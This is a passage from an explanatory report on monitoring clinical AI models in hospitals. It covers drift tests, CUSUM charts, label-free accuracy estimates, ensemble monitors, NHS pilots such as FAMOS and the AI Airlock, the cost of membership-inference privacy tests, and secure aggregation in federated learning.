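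The public can see a plot of the inputs that matter most to the predictor across all 200,000 admissions. They can also see a warning that the team had too few patients with rare metabolic diseases to know whether the predictor works for them. The warning would be more useful than the plot to someone with one of these diseases.

The operator also has to compare the versions released to different audiences. If the committee receives an average for all 140 patients and the public receives one for the 128 without the rare disease, anyone with both can work out the average for the 12 patients who have it. A register of every released explanation, including the exact group behind each figure, would let output checkers catch this before the second release.

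## Detecting changes in a model's inputs and performance

The exit check and the reporting package describe how the deterioration predictor worked on past admissions. Patients, treatments and laboratory equipment keep changing, so someone has to check the model regularly for drift. The hospital or the manufacturer usually does this for a released model. If the model stays inside the environment, the operator or the research team can do it, but at most once a month if new records arrive in monthly batches.

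Monitoring software stores every score with the patient's inputs, the time and the model version, and adds the patient's outcome to the record when it becomes available. It repeatedly compares recent inputs and scores with those from a reference period. If a measure crosses a preset limit, the software alerts staff, who look for the cause and decide whether to leave the model running, restrict its use, retrain it or withdraw it.

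The hospital can't have the training records, which would be the obvious reference for comparison. The team can still take out a table showing what share of the training admissions fell into each band of each input, and output checkers can review it like any other table. This is enough for the simplest tests. Tests that compare whole records need another reference, such as the hospital's own records from its first few months with the model. With that reference, any fault present from the first day will look normal.

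### Testing the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) compares how patients are spread across bands of one input, such as age, in two periods:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of patients in band i during the reference period, and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose the share of patients over 75 rises from 20% to 30%:

| Age | Reference | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
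| 75 or under | 80% | 70% | 0.013 |
| Over 75 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.054 |

By a convention from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 needs no action and a value above 0.25 is a major change. The hospital would therefore get no alert, even though the number of patients over 75 has risen by half.

The predictor's accuracy may have changed all the same. Suppose it gives a wrong result, either a missed deterioration or a false alert, for 10% of patients up to 75 and 20% of older ones, which is 12% overall. What happens next depends on who the additional older patients are:

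| Additional older patients | Their error rate | New overall error rate | PSI for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same mix as before | 20% | 13% | 0.054 |
| Care home residents with several diseases | 40% | 15% | 0.054 |
| People admitted for planned operations | 5% | 11.5% | 0.054 |

The index is the same in all three cases because it is calculated only from ages. If the age mix stayed the same, the index would be zero even if a new treatment changed which patients deteriorate.

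A fixed limit also does not adjust for the number of patients. With ten bands and 100 recent patients, the index averages about 0.09 by chance alone, so a small ward would get frequent false alerts.

Two-sample tests take the number of patients into account by calculating how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. This probability is the p-value, and people usually treat a value below 0.05 as a sign of real change. For 1,000 recent patients, a rise from 20% to 30% is almost eight standard deviations above what the hospital would expect, so a test would flag it. But with 100,000 patients, a test would also flag a rise from 20% to 20.5%, which is probably harmless, so a hospital needs both the p-value and the size of the change.

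The chi-squared test is the usual choice for comparing categories such as ward or sex between two periods. For a measurement such as lactate, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the value at which the share of patients below it differs most between the periods. If 70% of patients used to have a lactate below 2 and 55% do now, the gap at that value is 15 percentage points.

Testing inputs one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. For example, the spread of ages and the spread of lactate results could both stay the same while high lactate became more common in younger patients. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records instead. The software first calculates how similar pairs of patients are, and then

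MMD² = average similarity within the reference group + average similarity within the recent group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If the two groups come from the same population, the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the software mixes the groups, repeatedly splits them at random, and counts how often a random split gives a result at least as large as the original result.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

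Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tried MMD on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. An AI model estimated the probability of 14 findings in each image. One version of the test compared the images after a second network had compressed each into 512 numbers. Another compared only the model's 14 outputs, and a third combined the two. No version required the correct diagnoses.

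The arrival of COVID-19 provided a natural experiment, because X-rays with hazy patches in both lungs suddenly became common and fewer people came to hospital with other illnesses. The combined test detected this shift after a delay. The model's average AUC for the 14 findings hardly changed.

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift in the data. This is true, but a hospital may care more about whether drift in the data is a good sign of worse performance. In this case, the model seems to have done its original task about as well as before. COVID-19 was not one of its 14 findings, so the AUC couldn't measure how it handled the new disease. Software also extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote could have affected those answers.

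The researchers then created artificial changes by replacing part of the recent group with patients of one kind. They compared 4,000 images with 4,000 others and repeated each comparison ten times. The combined test detected a change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the group, but for inpatients or people over 65 the share had to reach 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they warn that such a test may protect some groups of patients better than others.

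The test was much less sensitive with fewer images. With 4,000 images, it detected an increase in men only when the researchers had replaced 40% of the group, which would make a group that started half male 70% male. With 500, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half the group. A large hospital might collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

Averages across all 14 findings changed by less than 3% in the tests that shifted patients between hospital sites. Results for single findings changed more, but they were also noisy, so a hospital that charted each one would have many random changes to investigate.

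The COVID-19 test compared two periods about a month apart and moved both forward over time. This works well for detecting sudden changes. But if the population ages slowly over five years, each month will look much like the one before, so a hospital should also compare new data with a fixed reference period.

### Charting errors as outcomes arrive

For the predictor, the true outcome is known after 24 hours, so the hospital can count actual mistakes. It should chart missed patients separately from false alerts, because alerts change what happens to patients. If staff respond to an alert by treating a patient who then recovers, the record shows an alert with no deterioration, so a predictor that helps patients can seem to produce more false alerts. The count of missed patients is less affected, since no alert prompted staff to treat them.

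Outcome records can also drift. The predictor counts a move to intensive care as deterioration, so recorded deterioration falls when intensive care is full and fewer patients move there. Staff should check whether intensive care was full before concluding that patients have become healthier.

Suppose about 50 patients deteriorate each week and the predictor normally misses 9 of them. One bad week means little, but several slightly bad weeks in a row may be a real decline. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess:

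Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

Here xₜ is the number of patients missed in week t, m is the expected number, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart starts at zero, can't go below it, and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. With m = 9, k = 2 and h = 10:

| Week | Patients missed | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 6 | 13 | 12 (alarm) |

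A chart that used each week's count separately, with the usual limit of three standard deviations, would have raised an alarm only at 18 or more missed patients in one week. Raising h reduces false alarms but slows detection. If the number of deteriorating patients varies a lot from week to week, the hospital should recalculate m each week as 18% of that number.

Counting errors at one alert threshold can miss a gradual change in the probabilities. A calibration check compares predicted risks with actual outcomes. Suppose 1,000 patients had an average predicted risk of 10%, so about 100 were expected to deteriorate, but 140 did. The ratio of observed to expected cases is 1.4, and an excess that large would rarely occur by chance. The AUC might not change, because it measures only whether the model ranks sicker patients higher. But a patient whose real risk is 35% might now score 27% and stay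 below the 30% alert threshold.

The hospital should repeat the check for low, medium and high scores, since overestimates for one group can cancel out underestimates for another. The Brier score is a common summary, calculated as the average of (predicted risk − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for patients who deteriorated and 0 for the rest. Kore and colleagues found that the Brier score was not much better than other averages at detecting drift, possibly because their model's probabilities were poorly calibrated from the start.

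Checking an AI's answer on an X-ray often requires someone to read the image again, so hospitals check a small sample. Kore and colleagues point out that the sample can become out of date. For example, a hospital might check 90 men and 10 women every month because that matches its patients. If the AI is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women, the check gives an error rate of about 9%. If the hospital later serves 90% women, the same check still gives 9%, but the real rate is about 19%. Input tests can detect this change in patients, so the hospital knows when to change the sample.

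### Estimating accuracy before outcomes are known

Some outcomes take years to learn, such as whether a patient's cancer returns, so several methods estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone. The simplest is to average the model's confidence. If a model is well calibrated and its average confidence is 85%, about 85% of its answers should be right. But calibration often fails when the data change, which is when the hospital needs the estimate.

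*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a model correctly classifies 88% of 10,000 held-out X-rays. The software finds the confidence level that 12% of those X-rays fall below, matching the model's error rate. If that level is 70%, and 17% of this month's X-rays fall below it, the model's estimated accuracy this month is 83%.

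They also prove that no method, including this one, can work for every kind of change. New inputs show which patients are arriving but not how those patients' inputs relate to their outcomes. Unless the hospital assumes something about that relation, the model could have many different accuracies on the same inputs.

Two common assumptions illustrate the problem. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk as before. Under label shift, more patients deteriorate, but those who deteriorate look the same as before. Suppose a very simple model alerts staff to everyone with high lactate, and the number of such patients rises from 170 to 240 per 1,000:

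| Per 1,000 patients | Reference period | Now, under covariate shift | Now, under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 170 | 240 | 240 |
| Deteriorate | 100 | 131 | 200 |
| Missed | 20 | 18 | 40 |
| False alerts | 90 | 127 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 85.5% | 88% |

The hospital sees only the first row until outcomes arrive. Under one assumption, the model misses slightly fewer patients than before. Under the other, it misses twice as many, even though its accuracy is higher than under the first assumption. Neither assumption is right if the laboratory's new equipment simply reads too high.

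Clinical knowledge can help to choose between assuming label shift and assuming covariate shift. A severe influenza season makes label shift more plausible, while a new agreement to take patients from another hospital may be closer to covariate shift. Anyone reporting a performance estimate made without outcome data should state which assumption it depends on.

In tests on photographs, text and other data, Garg and colleagues' method mostly estimated accuracy to within 5 percentage points, usually with much smaller errors than the alternatives. On versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that differed in how the images were gathered, its average error was 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. But on microscope images of cells, the data closest to medicine, its error was 4.5 points, only slightly lower than the 4.8 for average confidence.

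The method was least accurate when the new data contained subtypes missing from its training data, such as unfamiliar types of animal within a known category. Its average error on four such datasets ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. A hospital that opens a new specialist unit would face a similar problem. A performance estimate made without outcome data can justify collecting outcomes sooner, but it is too weak to show that a model is safe.

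### Comparing one model with five others

Garg and colleagues also tested estimating errors from how often two copies of a model disagree. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University developed this idea into a check on results for individual patients. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes their Ensemble Monitoring Model for software that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. They trained five networks of different designs to do the same task as a commercial product. When the product gives its answer, the monitor counts how many of the five agree. It doesn't need access to the product's parameters or to the true diagnosis.

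They tested the system on 2,919 past scans, with these results for a product that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared:

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The product was wrong four times as often when at least one network disagreed, so agreement is a useful indicator of whether the product is right. The five networks tended to agree about large bleeds and clearly normal brains. They disagreed more about small bleeds and features that resemble blood, such as calcium deposits.

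The main concern is the 138 cases that all six models got wrong. They make up less than 5% of the scans but 23% of the product's errors. Fang and colleagues divide the cases into positive and negative, and their counts match the 1,315 real bleeds in the dataset only if these labels refer to the product's answers. If so, 117 of the 138 were bleeds that all six models missed. The system would have marked each of these scans with increased confidence when a radiologist most needed to look again.

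Models can fail on the same case because it is hard or because they learned from similar data. The five networks learned from a public collection of 18,370 scans, and the researchers couldn't find out whether the product's developer had used the same collection. A hospital could have the same problem if it trained five more predictors on the same blood results as its deterioration predictor. If the laboratory's equipment began to read lactate too low, all six could miss the same patients and still agree perfectly.

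The benefit also depends on how common bleeds are. If the product reported a bleed, the system warned the radiologist when no more than two of the five agreed. If the product reported no bleed, it gave a warning only when all five disagreed. Fang and colleagues compared the relative gain in accuracy with the share of cases that a radiologist would recheck unnecessarily:

| Share of scans with a bleed | Product says "bleed": gain / unnecessary checks | Product says "no bleed": gain / unnecessary checks |
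|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

The system works best for catching false reports of a bleed when bleeds are rare. It helps least with finding missed bleeds in the same setting, where the product's "no bleed" answers are already 98% accurate. The two percentages in each cell are not directly comparable, because finding one missed bleed may justify many unnecessary checks.

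All the gains depend on the assumption that a radiologist who rechecks a scan always reaches the right answer. No radiologists used the warnings in the study, so it did not measure their accuracy, speed or workload. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues nevertheless say in a policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), that they demonstrated that the system can reduce radiologists' cognitive burden. The study supports the narrower claim that disagreement identifies scans the product is more likely to get wrong.

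The brief reports that performance differed between gender, age and racial groups, and that each new task needs its own labelled training data. The benefit of more training data began to level off at about 10,000 scans in the preprint, but at about a quarter of the collection, or 4,600 scans, in the brief. Few individual hospitals would have even 4,600 labelled brain scans.

Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track the level of agreement over weeks or months to look for signs of drift, but they have not tested this.

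### FAMOS and the AI Airlock

Fang and colleagues say in the brief that most AI systems in clinical use lack robust performance monitoring, and that radiology departments still rely mainly on retrospective reviews of small, hand-labelled samples. They don't report how many hospitals monitor their models, so this is an informed judgement from people who are proposing a solution.

The best-known British attempt to do more is the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), a dashboard made by the company Newton's Tree. According to the government's page *Newton’s Tree’s Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, the dashboard tracks the quality of an AI product's input data and changes in its outputs and in how staff use it. One dashboard can cover products from several suppliers. "Federated" means hospitals can compare results without sending patient data to one another.

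Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust piloted the service with AI products from other companies. In Newton's Tree's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, the company's chief executive says measurements reached the dashboard within 20 seconds of each AI output. He also reports that the pilot revealed faults in images, and that clinicians at one site were more inclined to accept the AI's answers without enough scrutiny.

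The 20-second figure is a useful technical result, but it only describes how fast a measurement appears. Staff would still need many cases to notice that a product had become less accurate. The chief executive gives no figures for detected faults, false alarms or effects on patients, and he doesn't explain how the company measured over-reliance. A high rate of acceptance could also mean that the AI was right more often at that site. To distinguish this from over-reliance, a hospital has to check how often clinicians accept wrong answers. Leeds radiologists compared their own readings with the AI's at regular intervals, so the trust may have the data to do this.

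The pilot was part of the MHRA's AI Airlock, and it encouraged the regulator. *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) says the work demonstrated that continuous real-time monitoring is important and could detect when clinicians become over-reliant on AI because of tiredness or time pressure. The MHRA wants guidance on such monitoring. The account gives no detection rates, so it does not show that monitoring detects over-reliance reliably.

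The second phase produced more numbers, though they came from a company, TORTUS, testing its own product, which listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. In its case study for the MHRA, TORTUS examined scope drift, which happens when a product starts to do more than its stated purpose. A note-taking tool might add a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. TORTUS says there is no established way to detect this, and that manufacturers depend largely on users reading every note.

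The company tested a program that looks for invented content and removes it. The program cut the share of text passages showing scope drift by about 86% in simulated consultations (from 2.2% to 0.3%), but by only 55% in real ones (from 2.9% to 1.3%). A second safeguard, against users who deliberately give the tool improper instructions, worked in simulation but made little difference in real use, probably because real users rarely give such instructions.

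TORTUS is in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products and no outside body reviews their surveillance. The company warns that manufacturers may therefore monitor the same risk in very different ways. According to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), the second phase strengthened the case for regulation that follows a product throughout its life.

### From an alarm to a decision

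An alarm shows that something has changed but rarely why. Kore and colleagues say there is no reliable automatic method for finding the cause of data drift, and they call for guidance for hospitals on what to do next. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, examines what has changed when input tests and output tests disagree, and what action that justifies. It notes that current guidance ties monitoring to a response the hospital has declared in advance.

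For the predictor, such a plan might include:

| What the monitoring finds | What staff check first | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate results jump overnight and other inputs stay the same | Laboratory equipment and units | Suspend the scores until the laboratory corrects the fault |
| More patients are over 75, with unchanged error rates in each age group | Whether there are enough outcomes to be sure | Keep the model and review it more often |
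| Deterioration is 40% more common than predicted at every level of risk | Whether staff now record outcomes differently | Recalibrate the model |
| The predictor misses more patients from one ward | The records of the missed patients | Stop using the score on that ward, then retrain |
| Missed patients increase everywhere and nobody can find the cause | Whether the hospital still runs the approved version | Withdraw the model |

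Checking the data first saves time, because a changed unit of measurement or a failed connection is easier to find and correct than a fault in the model.

Recalibration is the smallest change to the model itself. For the logistic regression, adding about 0.38 to the constant b raises a predicted risk from 10% to 14% and increases the other risks accordingly. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so recalibration can't help if it now ranks them badly.

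Retraining takes longer because, even under a predetermined change control plan, the team needs permission to use recent records and the new version has to pass the exit check. Meanwhile, the hospital has to decide whether a weaker predictor is better than none. If nurses have stopped using their paper chart because they rely on the alerts, switching the predictor off without bringing the chart back could leave patients less safe than before.

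The hospital also has to find out which patients may already have been harmed. It can search the stored scores for patients the predictor should have flagged since the change began, not just since the alarm. In the CUSUM example, the count of missed patients began to rise in week 2, four weeks before the alarm.

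## How fast and how completely a model can be monitored

Faster software would have barely shortened the four weeks before the CUSUM alarm, because the hospital had to wait for enough patients to deteriorate before it could tell a real decline in the model's performance from chance.

A delay like this is a limit of speed, meaning that the answer comes later than the hospital needs it. Monitoring also has limits of sight, where the people checking can't observe what they need to know, however long they wait. Better engineering could lift some of these limits but not others:

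| Limit | Kind | Could better engineering lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few patients have the event the model predicts | Speed | No, although pooling hospitals shortens the wait |
| The outcome takes weeks to happen | Speed | No, although an earlier outcome can sometimes stand in for it |
| Frequent tests produce too many false alarms | Speed | Partly, with better charts |
| Strong membership tests need many comparison models | Speed | Partly, with more processors and cheaper estimates |
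| Reviewers have too few hours | Speed | Partly, by automating routine checks |
| Treatment prevents the event the model predicted | Sight | No, the hospital needs assumptions or an experiment |
| A membership test misses small leaks | Sight | Partly, with more test records and stronger attacks |
| Encryption hides each hospital's contribution to a shared model | Sight | Largely, with checks at each hospital or special hardware |

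### How long a real decline takes to detect

Suppose another model scores 1,000 patients a week, and 2% of them have the event it predicts, which makes 20 events a week. The model's sensitivity, the share of these patients it flags, falls from 80% to 70%. The hospital tests only for a fall, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall this large. The number of events it needs is

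n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At 20 events a week, the hospital needs about 5.5 weeks of data. If the event is death within 30 days, it must also wait 30 days for the last outcomes.

| What the hospital wants to detect | Events per week | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
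| A fall to 70%, with outcomes known at once | 20 | 5.5 weeks |
| A fall to 70%, with outcomes known after 30 days | 20 | Nearly 10 weeks |
| A fall to 75%, with outcomes known at once | 20 | 21 weeks |
| A fall to 70% in a group that makes up 5% of patients | 1 | Over two years |

By the 109th event, the model has missed about 11 more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity. The 30-day label delay adds about 9 more, because the model keeps missing two extra patients a week while the hospital waits for labels. In the small group, the model also misses about 11 more patients by the 109th event, but over two years.

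Ten similar hospitals that pooled their results would see ten events a week in the small group, and would need 11 weeks instead of 109 to detect a decline. But pooling works only for a decline that affects all of them. If one hospital's laboratory had a fault, the other nine hospitals' results would dilute its effect.

### The trade-off between false alarms and delay

A hospital that runs one test a week at the 5% level will get about 2.6 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. If it tests 50 data streams, such as five measures on each of ten wards, it will get about 130. Investigating them at half a day each would take 65 working days, and staff who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully.

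With only 20 events a week, a weekly test that keeps its false alarm rate below 5% would detect the fall to 70% in only about 23% of weeks. Tightening all 50 tests to the 0.1% level would bring false alarms back to 2.6 a year, but each test would then need about 263 events, or 13 weeks of data, to have the same 80% chance of detecting the fall.

Sequential charts such as CUSUM make better use of the data because they carry evidence over from week to week. They still involve a trade-off between false alarms and delay, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes as the central problem of the field. Gary Lorden developed the first worst-case theory in 1971, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work in statistics. He set a minimum for the average time between false alarms, then asked which chart has the shortest average delay if the change comes at the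 least favourable moment. For CUSUM, that moment is when the chart is at zero, with no accumulated evidence. He proved that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are rare.

For the model above, a CUSUM chart designed to detect a fall from 80% to 70%, and updated after every event, would perform roughly as follows:

| Average time between false alarms on one chart | Average delay from a standing start | False alarms a year on 50 charts |
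|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 3 weeks | 130 |
| 1 year | 4.4 weeks | 50 |
| 10 years | 8.2 weeks | 5 |
| 50 years | 11 weeks | 1 |

The delay grows much more slowly than the time between false alarms. Making false alarms 50 times rarer, from one a year to one in 50 years, adds less than seven weeks to the delay. A hospital with many charts should therefore usually choose high thresholds, except where a few weeks' delay could lead to deaths.

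The average time between false alarms can mislead a hospital planning staff time. A chart that averages one false alarm a year has about a 22% chance of producing at least one in any three months. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) reports an argument that, for many kinds of surveillance, the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period is the better measure.

### How treatment hides errors

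The arithmetic so far assumes that the hospital can count the model's mistakes, but the model's warnings can change the outcomes. Suppose 20 patients in one week would have the event without extra treatment. The model flags 16 of them and misses 4. Staff treat the 16 and prevent the event in half of them. The records now show 12 events, of which the model flagged 8, and the 8 warnings that helped staff prevent an event look like false alarms. The model's sensitivity therefore appears to be 67% instead of 80%.

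Treatment can also hide a real decline. Suppose the model's sensitivity falls to 70%, so it flags 14 patients and misses 6. Staff have also become less willing to act on its alerts, and treatment prevents only 2 events. The records show 18 events, 12 of them flagged, which is 67% again. A chart of missed patients would eventually show the rise from 4 to 6, but not whether the flagged patients' risk scores are still right.

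Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. They give the example of TREWS, an American sepsis warning system that led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner. Clinicians' responses to its alerts also depended on their earlier experience with it, so the effect of treatment on the records is unlikely to stay constant.

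The simplest remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes the model has not altered. But most of these patients had low scores, so the model's overall error rate or AUC among them can change just because staff treat different people. Feng and colleagues instead compare predicted and actual risk among untreated patients with the same score. They show that this comparison works if either of two assumptions holds.

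One assumption is conditional exchangeability, which means that treated and untreated patients with the same score have the same underlying risk. The hospital can also adjust for other recorded factors, such as age. The assumption fails if two patients both score 40% but a nurse treats only one of them because that patient looks worse in a way nobody recorded.

The other assumption, time-constant selection bias, allows for unrecorded judgement as long as its effect doesn't change. Suppose that among patients with a 40% score, the untreated ones have an actual risk of 30%, because staff treat the sicker patients. If the risk among the untreated later rises to 38%, the assumption implies that the risk among all patients with that score has also risen by 8 points. The assumption fails if staff lose confidence in the model and rely more on their own judgement, which may well happen when the model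 is getting worse. In a simulation where both changes happened at once, the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%, although Feng and colleagues think this exact coincidence is unlikely.

Too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has become inaccurate. Feng and colleagues simulated a ward where staff treated nearly everyone with a score above 50% and almost nobody else. When the model became inaccurate mainly for the highest-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with less trusting staff, because few of those patients remained untreated. Trust made little difference when the change affected low-risk patients just as much.

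Regular retraining also delayed alarms in the simulations, but this was because the updated model often recovered from a small change before the chart had enough evidence for an alarm. In real surgical records, the chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a fixed model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. A hospital that retrains its model has to use separate patients for retraining and monitoring, or the statistical guarantee fails.

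Alternatively, the hospital can give more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. If patients of a certain kind have only a 5% chance of going untreated, each untreated one counts as 20. The hospital must know those chances accurately, and they change as staff gain or lose trust in the model. A few patients with very large weights can also dominate the result.

The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's alerts from a random group of patients, who then receive usual care. This needs fewer assumptions, but staff must not treat the group differently because of what they have learned from other patients' alerts. If the hospital withholds alerts from 5% of patients, that group will have about one event a week, so detecting a fall to 70% takes over two years. If treatment prevents half of correctly predicted events, about 40 patients would suffer an event in that time that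 an alert could have prevented. Withholding alerts from half of all patients would detect the fall in 11 weeks, with about the same number of preventable events. Withholding that many alerts is hard to justify for a model that clearly helps, but much easier for a new one with no demonstrated benefit.

### The cost of strong membership tests

Computing time is the main limit on monitoring what a model has memorised about patients. A released model's parameters don't change, so it doesn't memorise anything new on the ward. Repeating membership tests is useful during training, after each retraining, and when researchers publish a stronger attack.

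The strongest tests compare the model with many others trained with and without each record. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, set out the cost in hours on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that trains most neural networks. They also offer a much cheaper estimate:

| Model | Comparison models | Strong test | Cheap estimate |
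|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks (median of 37) | 64 | 20.6 GPU-hours | 3 seconds |
| Language model with 10 million parameters | 127 | 9 GPU-hours | 3 minutes |
| Language model with about 1 billion parameters | 127 | 932 GPU-hours | 4.9 GPU-hours |

The figures for language models were calculated rather than measured. Testing the largest model once would take one processor 39 days, so testing it every week would keep five to six processors running continuously. Dodd and colleagues list continuous monitoring of regularly retrained models as one use for which this is too much computation.

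Health models can be far larger. Silverman reports in *Health model Nightingale AI powers ahead with new supercomputer time and data* that the government awarded an Imperial College London project one million GPU-hours for its next phase. If one training run used a tenth of that, training 128 comparison models would take 12.8 million GPU-hours, almost 13 times the award.

Using fewer comparison models weakens the test. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models to measure this. The attack's AUC rose by 13.3% when they went from 1 comparison model to 8, and by another 7.6% from 8 to 64. Going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%, so a team gains little from training more than 128.

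Under normal training conditions, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. But when Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Developers often train hospital models on the same records dozens of times, so they shouldn't rely on the lower figure.

For most image models, Dodd and colleagues' low-compute estimate is the share of held-out records with a higher loss than 99.9% of the training records. A large share suggests that the model has memorized difficult training records, because equally difficult records outside the training data still have high losses. On image models, the estimate was within about 4 percentage points of the strong test's true positive rate. On text and tables, including Texas hospital stays, the typical error was about 10 points, and the method tended to overestimate the risk. Dodd and colleagues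 recommend recalibrating it for each type of task, which requires running some strong tests.

An operator could run the low-compute estimate after every retraining and run the strong test only if the estimate rises. But the estimate is a single figure for the whole model, so it doesn't show which patients are exposed.

Even a test that is practical to run may miss a leak. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) want re-identification tests to come with a detection limit, the smallest leak they can reliably find, as laboratory tests do. Suppose a membership test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, and the operator tries it on 1,000 training records. One flag is likely by chance, so the operator might treat four as a warning. If the model exposes 400 of its 200,000 training patients, the sample would include about two of them. The operator would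 then expect about three flags in total, and would miss the leak roughly two times in three.

Using more test records lowers this limit, but only for the kind of attack the operator tries. Draft European guidelines on anonymisation, published in July 2026, ask organisations to document their tests. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the draft doesn't explain how to validate a test. They recommend trying the test first on cases with a known leak, and testing a model before release, while the original records still exist.

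### Shortages of processors and reviewers

Hetherington and Abubakar (2026), in *NHS Secure Data Environments, University Compute Infrastructure, and the UK’s International Competitiveness*, report that most regional NHS environments lack the graphics processors (GPUs) that modern AI research requires. Where GPUs are available, they usually come bundled with commercial cloud services at four to ten times the price of university-owned equipment. If a GPU-hour cost £1 at a university, the 932-hour test would cost about £3,700 to £9,300 in such an environment. The briefing comes from University College London, and universities would benefit if the NHS used their equipment more.

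DARE UK's national survey, *Understanding the TRE landscape* (2025), gives a more favourable impression. It reports that 70% of British environments now offer GPU or AI computing, up from under half in 2023. Both reports may be right, because the survey included many environments besides 11 of the 12 NHS England ones, and the published figure doesn't separate them. An environment with a single GPU might also count towards the 70% and still be unable to train 64 comparison models.

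An environment that lacks computing power can borrow a supercomputer. *The rise of new English Secure Data Environments* (Denholm, 2025) lists access to local or national machines as the answer to the computing problem. In *FRIDGE* (O'Reilly, 2026), the Alan Turing Institute's director of research engineering describes a system that isolates part of a national supercomputer and gives an existing environment control of it. This removes a limit on speed, but it requires trust in the supercomputer's owner, who has agreed not to look inside the isolated part but is still technically able to.

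Reviewers' time is also limited, though routine checks are quick. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that about 55% of a sample of 75 reviews took less than 10 minutes, and about 95% took less than 30. Yet only 49% of requests received a response within two days, and 91% within seven. Requests therefore spent most of that time waiting, which more staff or better scheduling could reduce.

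These reviews covered conventional statistics, since OpenSAFELY doesn't support neural networks. By late 2022 it was receiving more than 40 requests a month, or about 7 hours of work at 10 minutes each. If a specialist took two days to assess one neural network, that would be about twice as long as a month of these reviews. DARE UK's *Interest Group (IG) Charter*, written in 2023, says that the teams running many environments, and possibly all, felt unequipped to assess such models. It proposes a shared pool of experts, which makes sense because few environments would need a full-time expert.

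The load is large across the country, with nearly 7,000 active projects a year at 63 organisations (DARE UK, 2026). At the Office for National Statistics, two people independently check every result, and DARE UK's *SOAR* describes a trial of software to help them. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes one such tool, which checks a table for disclosure risk as the researcher produces it. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) applies a similar idea to one family of AI models, assessing them in stages to leave experts more time for the riskiest cases.

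### Monitoring a model trained at several hospitals

In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own patients' data and sends the resulting parameter changes, called an update, to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the updates and sends the improved model back for another round.

An update can reveal information about a hospital's patients, so many systems hide it through secure aggregation. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (2025) uses a common version in which every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret number. One hospital adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. For a single parameter, the calculation might be:

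| Hospital | True update | Secret numbers | Sent to the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +13 and +5 | 22 |
| B | 7 | −13 and +8 | 2 |
| C | −2 | −5 and −8 | −15 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the coordinator gets the correct total but can't work out any hospital's update. Real systems use much larger random numbers.

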